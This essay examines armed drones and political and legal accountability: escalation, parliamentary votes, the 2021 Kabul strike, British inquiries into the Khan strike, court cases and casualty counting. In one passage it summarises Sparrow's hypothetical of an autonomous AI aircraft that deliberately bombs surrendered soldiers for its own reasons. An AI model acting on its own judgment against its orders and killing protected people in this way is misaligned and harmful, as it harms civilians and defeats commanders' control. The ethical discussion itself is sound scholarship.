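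In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games with military and security professionals and found that players responded less aggressively when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. The United States showed similar restraint in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said that killing possibly 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Governments may be more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but they may also find it easier to avoid escalation after losing one.

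### Does a drone replace a larger attack?

Drones reduce violence if they replace an invasion or a heavier bomb, and increase it if the government would otherwise have done nothing or made an arrest. In the Khan case, the likely alternatives were a piloted jet, a special forces raid or waiting. Waiting also carries a risk, as Simpson warned that people at home may die if a government gives up strikes on terrorists. In the case of the boats, the US Coast Guard had long stopped suspected smugglers at sea and arrested them, so the drones replaced a less violent method that also gave suspects a trial.

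Britain's campaign against Islamic State was a more mixed case. Bennett thinks drones may have led Britain to use force more often, and points out that its Reapers took part for almost a decade. But he reports that just over 5,000 of some 11,500 British missions between August 2014 and September 2022 involved Reapers. Parliament also approved the campaign, first in Iraq and then in Syria. Drones may have made it easier to continue for so long, but Britain was willing to send pilots as well.

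The claim that drones make governments more willing to use force is most convincing for small, repeated attacks on people who cannot strike back, and much weaker for large wars. But parliamentary rules mostly concern large wars, and small attacks tend to fall below the scale at which members get a vote.

### Should soldiers share the risk?

*Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones* (Enemark, 2023) suggests that states should use armed drones only together with ground personnel, crewed ships or crewed aircraft. This would expose a state's own people to the danger that drones remove, so its government would be less tempted to use force without good reason. States would adopt this principle voluntarily.

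The rule's wording would not have stopped the boat strikes. The drones came from crewed naval ships, so the military was already combining them with "inhabited maritime vessels", but the crews were too far away to be in danger. To have its intended effect, the rule would have to require real risk to soldiers, and a government would then be endangering them mainly to make its politicians more careful. Few parliaments would vote for that, and Germany's would be particularly unlikely to, because the defence ministry there wanted armed drones to protect its soldiers.

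Another of Enemark's principles would restrict drone use more by allowing a strike only to protect people who face an immediate threat of serious harm. A strike on a boat that may be carrying drugs would not qualify, and a strike on a man travelling in a car near Raqqa would qualify only if the government could show that an attack was imminent. Soldiers under fire could still call for a drone strike, but armies would have to give up many attacks on enemies who are resting or moving, even though the law of war allows such attacks.

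Parliaments can also tie the requirement for a vote to the force used, so that it applies even when none of their own country's personnel are at risk. A law could start the 60-day clock with the first lethal strike abroad, wherever the operator sits, and apply the same clock to further strikes in the same campaign. For loitering munitions, the authorisation could also specify the area, the permitted targets and whether a drone may attack after losing contact with its operator.

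## Who answers for a drone strike

If an authorised drone strike kills the wrong people, there are four kinds of accountability. Prosecutors can charge individuals with a crime, but they usually have to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. Other states or an international court can hold the attacking state responsible for breaking international law. A parliament can make ministers explain themselves, change the policy or resign. Victims can receive redress, such as money, medical care or an apology, which a government can offer without admitting that anyone broke the law.

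Many people make decisions before a drone strikes, and each can fairly answer only for what they knew and could change.

| Person | What they decide | What they could answer for | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | How the software recognises targets and when it aborts | Hiding a known fault, or careless testing | Employer, courts |
| Supplier | What it tells the buyer and how it protects updates | Misleading test results, a badly protected update server | Ministry, courts |
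| Approving official | Whether the tests and safeguards are good enough | Approving a drone without realistic tests | Minister, parliament |
| Commander | Where and in which mode the drone attacks | Sending it where its known errors are likely to kill civilians | Military prosecutors, superiors |
| Operator | Which target to mark, and whether to abort | Ignoring civilians on the screen | Military prosecutors, superiors |

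The programmer may leave a small error rate, the official may accept it, and the operator may have ten seconds to notice a mistake. A strike can then go wrong without any of them committing a crime.

### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a sufficiently autonomous weapon would leave nobody to blame. In his example, an aircraft controlled by advanced artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. It does so for its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction.

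Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be responsible. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets. He also compares them to the parents of grown-up children, because a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. The commander accepts a risk by sending the machine into battle, as with artillery, but punishing the commander would be unfair if the machine really chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer.

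Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He considers this the least respect that people owe their enemies, whose relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares the weapons most closely to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

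Other philosophers think people can close this gap. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a sufficiently senior person could sign what they call a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the person would have agreed to the risk. Robillard (2017) writes in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* that there are "no killer robots, just us", rejecting the idea that machines are separate agents.

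Sparrow's argument is weak when applied to today's drones, and he accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble other long-range weapons that may go astray. If a drone loses its link after an operator has marked a vehicle, the software only steers. The operator has chosen the target and the commander has allowed the attack to continue, so both can answer for the result.

A drone that searches for tanks after losing its link is a harder case, but its software has an error rate, not reasons of its own. Suppose an army launches 500 such drones and each has a 1 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. The commander cannot know which drones will hit one, but should expect about five to. A commander who knows this figure can fairly answer for sending the drones over a busy road. If nobody measured it, the official who approved the drone has more to answer for, and if the supplier hid it,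 the supplier has more to answer for. The gap in responsibility here comes from missing information, which a ministry can address.

Criminal law still leaves a gap, because prosecutors generally have to prove that a person meant to attack civilians to convict them of that war crime. A commander who expected five accidental hits did not mean to attack civilians. State responsibility is broader. Additional Protocol I makes a warring state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and the state cannot avoid that responsibility by blaming its software. But an honest mistake may not break the law of war, and then the victims may have no claim even against the state.

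In question 4 of their 2026 inquiry, AfD members asked the German government who is responsible under international law, and who is liable, if an autonomous system attacks civilians because of a software error or an AI "hallucination". In the Bundestag document, the government replied in April that a legal assessment is possible only case by case. It also referred to its earlier answer that the Bundeswehr always follows the law when it uses AI.

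The government was right about individuals, whose guilt depends on what they knew. But it could have said in general that Germany is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use. Its reference to the earlier answer was circular, since the question was what happens when something goes wrong.

It also left out earlier German court rulings on liability. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan that killed dozens of civilians. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that victims of the Bundeswehr's combat operations abroad cannot claim damages under Germany's law on official liability. Under that precedent, a family whose relatives died abroad because of a software error would have little chance in a German civil court.

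### When someone else may have been in control

A jammed drone still follows the rules its own side loaded before launch, so that side answers for what it does. A spoofed drone follows the same rules in the wrong place because someone has sent it a false navigation signal. The sender caused the error, but the army that launched the drone shares the blame if it knew about spoofing in the area and relied on satellite navigation alone. If the enemy takes full control of the drone, the enemy answers for the attack, and the original owner answers at most for poor protection, such as leaving the command link unencrypted.

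A false software update spreads responsibility among more parties. An intruder may have written it, a supplier may have failed to protect its server, and the army may have installed the update without testing it.

Governments have a motive to claim falsely that a drone was hijacked. After a drone hits a hospital, for example, blaming hackers is easier than admitting a bad decision, and outsiders can rarely disprove the claim. An enemy that did interfere can deny it just as easily. The government that launched the drone should therefore have to produce the records of the strike, because usually no one else has them.

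### What investigators need

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Video, with the times when the camera took each image and the crew saw it | What the crew could have noticed before the attack |
| Commands, with proof of who sent them | Who launched or redirected the drone, or tried to stop it |
| Link status in each direction | Whether an order to abort could have arrived |
| Position according to satellite navigation and other sensors | Whether someone fed the drone a false position |
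| Software version and settings | Whether it was the version that testers and lawyers had approved |
| Target selection, with the image and the software's score | Whether a person or software chose the target, and how certain the match was |

Investigators need to know whether the link was working in each direction because a crew can wrongly believe that its commands are not reaching the aircraft, as happened before the Predator crash of March 2016.

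Investigators need both the time the camera recorded the video and the time the crew saw it, because the satellite link delays the video. An investigator who has only the camera's time could wrongly conclude that the crew saw a child before firing.

Apart from the video, these records are small. A drone that stored 200 bytes ten times a second would produce 3.6 megabytes in half an hour, while video at the old Predator's rate of 4.5 megabits per second would take up about a gigabyte. Even over a poor link, a loitering munition could send a short log until it lost contact. For anything recorded after that, investigators would need a memory chip that survived the explosion. Wreckage sometimes helps. Ukrainian specialists, for example, have read data from computers in Russian drones.

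The army should also sign each record digitally and keep a copy outside the unit that carried out the strike, or the people under investigation will control the evidence.

### The Kabul strike

It is possible that nobody will answer for a drone strike, even when its operators have hours of video and a working link to the drone. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport.

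General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command, described the strike at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before it, his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, which repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six Reaper drones watched a compound that Islamic State was believed to use. A white Corolla arrived there at 8:52 a.m., and American forces followed it for eight hours.

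The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old who worked for the American aid group Nutrition and Education International. A strike cell in Qatar watched men load the car at the group's office and thought they were handling explosives. Reporters from the New York Times and the Washington Post later found that Ahmadi had been carrying water, according to Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021).

At 4:51 p.m. Ahmadi backed the car into a residential compound about three kilometres from the airport. Two minutes later, a Hellfire missile hit the car. The strike cell had reported only two adults, one in it and one beside it. The missile killed Ahmadi, his children Zamir, 20, Faisal, 16, and Farzad, 10, and his cousin Naser, 30. It also killed five younger children: Arwin, 7, Benyamin, 6, Malika, 3, Somaya, 3, and Hayat, 2. CIVIC (2021), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, published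 their names and ages.

A later review found that surveillance video had shown a child in the area two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die Magazine. That was enough time to stop the attack, even over a satellite link.

The military first said it had no indications of civilian casualties. About six hours after the strike, Central Command acknowledged that there might have been some. On 1 September Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, still called it a "righteous strike". According to Common Dreams, the New York Times later obtained internal documents showing that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and concluded within three hours that at least three children had died. It is unclear whether Milley knew this when he spoke.

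On 17 September, after investigations by the two newspapers and CNN, McKenzie called the strike a tragic mistake and said he was "fully responsible" for it and its outcome. The large fireball that the strike cell had taken for exploding bombs probably came from a propane tank behind the car. McKenzie had ordered an investigation within 24 hours of the strike, so the military might have admitted the error without the journalists. But their reports made the original story much harder to maintain.

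The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly. His published summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), found no violation of law. It blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to treat new information as support for existing beliefs. According to Janes, Said told reporters that the intelligence was probably sound but that people had linked it to the wrong house and car. He recommended steps against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a review of how the military checks for civilians before a strike. The full report is classified.

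Defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked General McKenzie and the head of US Special Operations Command whether anyone should face consequences. McKenzie therefore helped decide the matter, although he had called himself fully responsible. *US Military Will Not Punish Personnel Over Deadly Errant Strike in Kabul* (Babb, 2021) reports that Austin approved their recommendations in December and nobody was punished. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said there was not a strong enough case for "personal accountability" (TRT World, *'God will punish them'*).

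The relatives had little more success in getting redress. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. pledges to pay relatives of Afghan civilians killed in drone strike* (2021) reported that the Pentagon promised them condolence payments in October 2021, but that Ahmadi's brother Emal learned of the offer from the aid group. The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023) reported that the money had still not arrived in May 2023. In Drop Site News' *Kabul Drone Strike Survivors Give First Interview in the U.S*, survivors said they were tired of waiting and had moved from California to Kansas City because it was cheaper. Congress authorises $3 million a year for condolence payments, but the Pentagon told Drop Site News that it had made only one since 2020.

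People made every decision in the Kabul strike, and the outcome still resembled Sparrow's responsibility gap. The work was spread among many people, and military investigators found mistakes, but commanders decided not to punish anyone. An autonomous drone could make this worse by adding decisions that no person made. It might also leave less evidence, because a drone operating without a communications link might leave no video to release. After the Kabul strike, lawsuits forced the release of about 25 minutes of video, according to The Hill's *Declassified videos show US drone strike that killed 10 Afghan civilians*, and 66 redacted pages of a military investigation, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

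### Two British inquiries

After the RAF drone strike on Reyaad Khan in Syria in 2015, two parliamentary committees sought a full account. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *The Government's policy on the use of drones for targeted killing* (2016) that the police were under much stricter scrutiny than the armed forces. An independent commission had to examine every death that followed contact with the police, even if nobody complained, but no such rule applied when the state killed someone abroad outside an armed conflict.

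An inquest was unlikely too. A coroner has to investigate a violent death only if the body is in or near the coroner's area, and Khan died in Syria. Coroners also lack the security clearance to examine secret intelligence. A tribunal can hear complaints against the intelligence services, but relatives have to bring the case.

The committee accepted that Khan's killing was part of an armed conflict. It was more concerned about future strikes outside armed conflict, where it believed human rights law would require an independent investigation. It warned that unclear rules could expose drone crews and ministers to prosecution for murder. The government refused to let the committee question its lawyers and would not say whether it kept a list of people it planned to kill. Ministers wanted to answer only to Parliament, but the committee thought the courts should also have a role.

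The second inquiry, by the Intelligence and Security Committee, had access to secret material, receiving 25 intelligence reports and two assessments by the security service MI5. It concluded in *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017) that Khan had posed a very serious threat. It also found that the government's assessment had changed without explanation. In March 2015 government analysts thought that killing only Khan or only his associate Junaid Hussain would not significantly disrupt their plots, but by July the assessment considered the effect of killing Khan alone.

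David Cameron, who as prime minister had approved military action against Khan, limited the inquiry to the threat Khan posed. The government therefore withheld a submission to the foreign secretary dated 1 April 2015, which the committee regarded as the central document. It also refused to provide material on how the military assessed the risk to other people. Without the submission, the committee could not judge how ministers had decided that an attack was imminent or assure Parliament that it had the full facts.

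The published report also omits much of the original text. The committee finished it in December 2016 and received the last requests for cuts on 12 April 2017, six days before Theresa May called an early election. The committee would normally have spent weeks challenging the requests, but it accepted them all so that it could publish before Parliament dissolved. Much of the section on the other people in Khan's car is blank, so readers cannot use it to check Cameron's statement that no civilians died.

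In her December response, May (2017) defended the strike and quoted the committee's praise for the intelligence services, but did not mention the documents the government had withheld. Defty (2019), in *When will the government respond to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s report*, noted that the government had still not replied in detail after two years, although it had promised to respond to such reports within 60 days.

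Rights and Security International's *Limited accountability* questions whether the committee is independent enough to investigate such strikes, since the prime minister nominates its members and can restrict its inquiries. But the members publicly called the government's failure to provide documents "profoundly disappointing". Their main weakness was that they had no power to get the documents.

### One strike in two courts

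On 29 August 2012 a US drone strike on the village of Khashamir in Yemen killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. The three men they had gone to meet also died. Relatives of Salem and Waleed took their case to American and German courts.

In *Jaber v. United States*, the family asked for a declaration that the strike had been unlawful. A federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case in June 2017 without deciding whether the strike was lawful. Under the political question doctrine, American judges leave certain decisions to the president and Congress, and the court held that it could not second-guess the choice of a military target. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the ruling but added a separate opinion in which she called congressional oversight "a joke".

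In Germany, the relatives argued that the government had to act against the use of the American relay station at Ramstein for unlawful strikes. A court in Münster partly agreed in 2019 and ordered the government to check whether American operations through Ramstein complied with international law. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that ruling in 2020, and the Constitutional Court rejected the relatives' complaint on 15 July 2025.

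The Constitutional Court nevertheless held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from another state's attacks. The duty requires a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger that the other state is systematically violating international law. The judges did not decide whether the relay station was a sufficient connection. They found no serious danger of systematic violations, because they considered the American criteria for choosing military targets defensible.

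The relatives gained nothing from the ruling, but it set out a test that future claimants can try to meet. They would have to show a pattern of unlawful strikes, and the United States holds most of the evidence. Isolated unlawful strikes would probably not be enough.

The question of responsibility can also arise when one country helps another with its strikes. The Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out that a state breaks international law if it knowingly helps another state act unlawfully. In February 2016 Britain let the United States use its bases for an air strike in Libya that reportedly killed 41 people. The defence secretary said he had verified the operation was legal, but the committee wanted the government to explain its legal basis.

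### How three countries count civilian deaths

Parliaments cannot question a minister about deaths that the military has not acknowledged. The Pentagon must report civilian casualties to Congress every year. Its report for 2025 listed 153 civilians killed and 243 wounded, all in three strikes in Yemen that April, according to Ariana News' *US military operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, Pentagon assessment shows*. The 2024 figures were two killed and two wounded. As of February 2026, Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen.

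The Pentagon's annual count of civilian casualties for Congress includes an incident only if the military thinks it "more likely than not" harmed civilians. By that standard, the Pentagon recorded no civilian casualties in the Caribbean or eastern Pacific in 2025, although its strikes on boats killed many people there. The military does not count these deaths as civilian casualties because it treats the people on board as legitimate targets. The number Congress receives therefore depends on how the executive itself classifies the people killed.

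The Pentagon's report does not cover strikes by the CIA. President Obama had ordered the government to publish yearly figures for strikes outside war zones, including those by the CIA, but President Trump cancelled that requirement in 2019.

Britain has no comparable law requiring an annual report on civilian casualties. It has acknowledged one civilian death from its own air strikes against Islamic State, in March 2018, when a motorbike crossed into the target area at the last moment during a Reaper strike in Syria. One death in thousands of missions would require extraordinarily accurate targeting. The military more likely failed to count some victims, because it relied heavily on aerial video, which cannot show who is inside a collapsed building.

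The Netherlands has been more willing to examine a past mistake, though only after years of secrecy. In June 2015, Dutch F-16s, which are piloted jets, bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives stored there blew up and killed at least 70 civilians. The government told parliament at the time that it knew of no civilian deaths. The broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed the Dutch role only in 2019. The government later paid for local rebuilding projects but did not compensate individuals.

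An independent Dutch commission, led by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager, criticised the defence ministry in January 2025 for how it had informed parliament. The ministry had told the commission that video of the strike no longer existed, but found it a few weeks after the commission's report came out. If investigators had received their own copy in 2015, they would not have had to rely on the ministry to look for it.

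### Secrecy and independent review

Governments have good reasons to keep details of a strike secret. A full account could endanger an informant by revealing how the government found its target, or show enemies what makes a crew hold fire. Cameron also argued that a wider inquiry into the Khan strike would take staff away from a continuing operation against Khan's network.

These arguments are strong against publishing everything but weaker against showing it to a committee in private. Members of the Intelligence and Security Committee are bound by the Official Secrets Act and regularly see highly classified material. When the government withheld the submission of 1 April from them, it argued that the document was outside the inquiry's scope, not that it was too dangerous to share.

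The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed that the government automatically refer every lethal strike outside armed conflict to the Intelligence and Security Committee, give it all the relevant information about the military operation, and let it take legal advice from lawyers outside the government. Cameron refused automatic referral, saying the Intelligence and Security Committee should decide its own work, although he had set the scope of its inquiry into the Khan strike a week earlier.

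These proposals would miss most drone strikes, because armies mainly use drones in armed conflicts. For semi-automated drones, a better trigger for an investigation would be a credible report of civilian deaths or of an attack on the wrong object after the drone lost its link to the operator. Investigators with security clearance could then secure the records at once, before anyone knows whom the evidence will incriminate. They should include a specialist who can read the drone's logs, and they should not report to the commander who ordered the strike.

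The investigators could keep sources and methods secret and still publish who died, whether the link worked, whether a person or software chose the target, and whether the victims will receive compensation. The Air Force published a short summary of its classified Kabul report within about two months of the strike. An independent body could publish a summary as quickly and list the documents that officials refused to show it.
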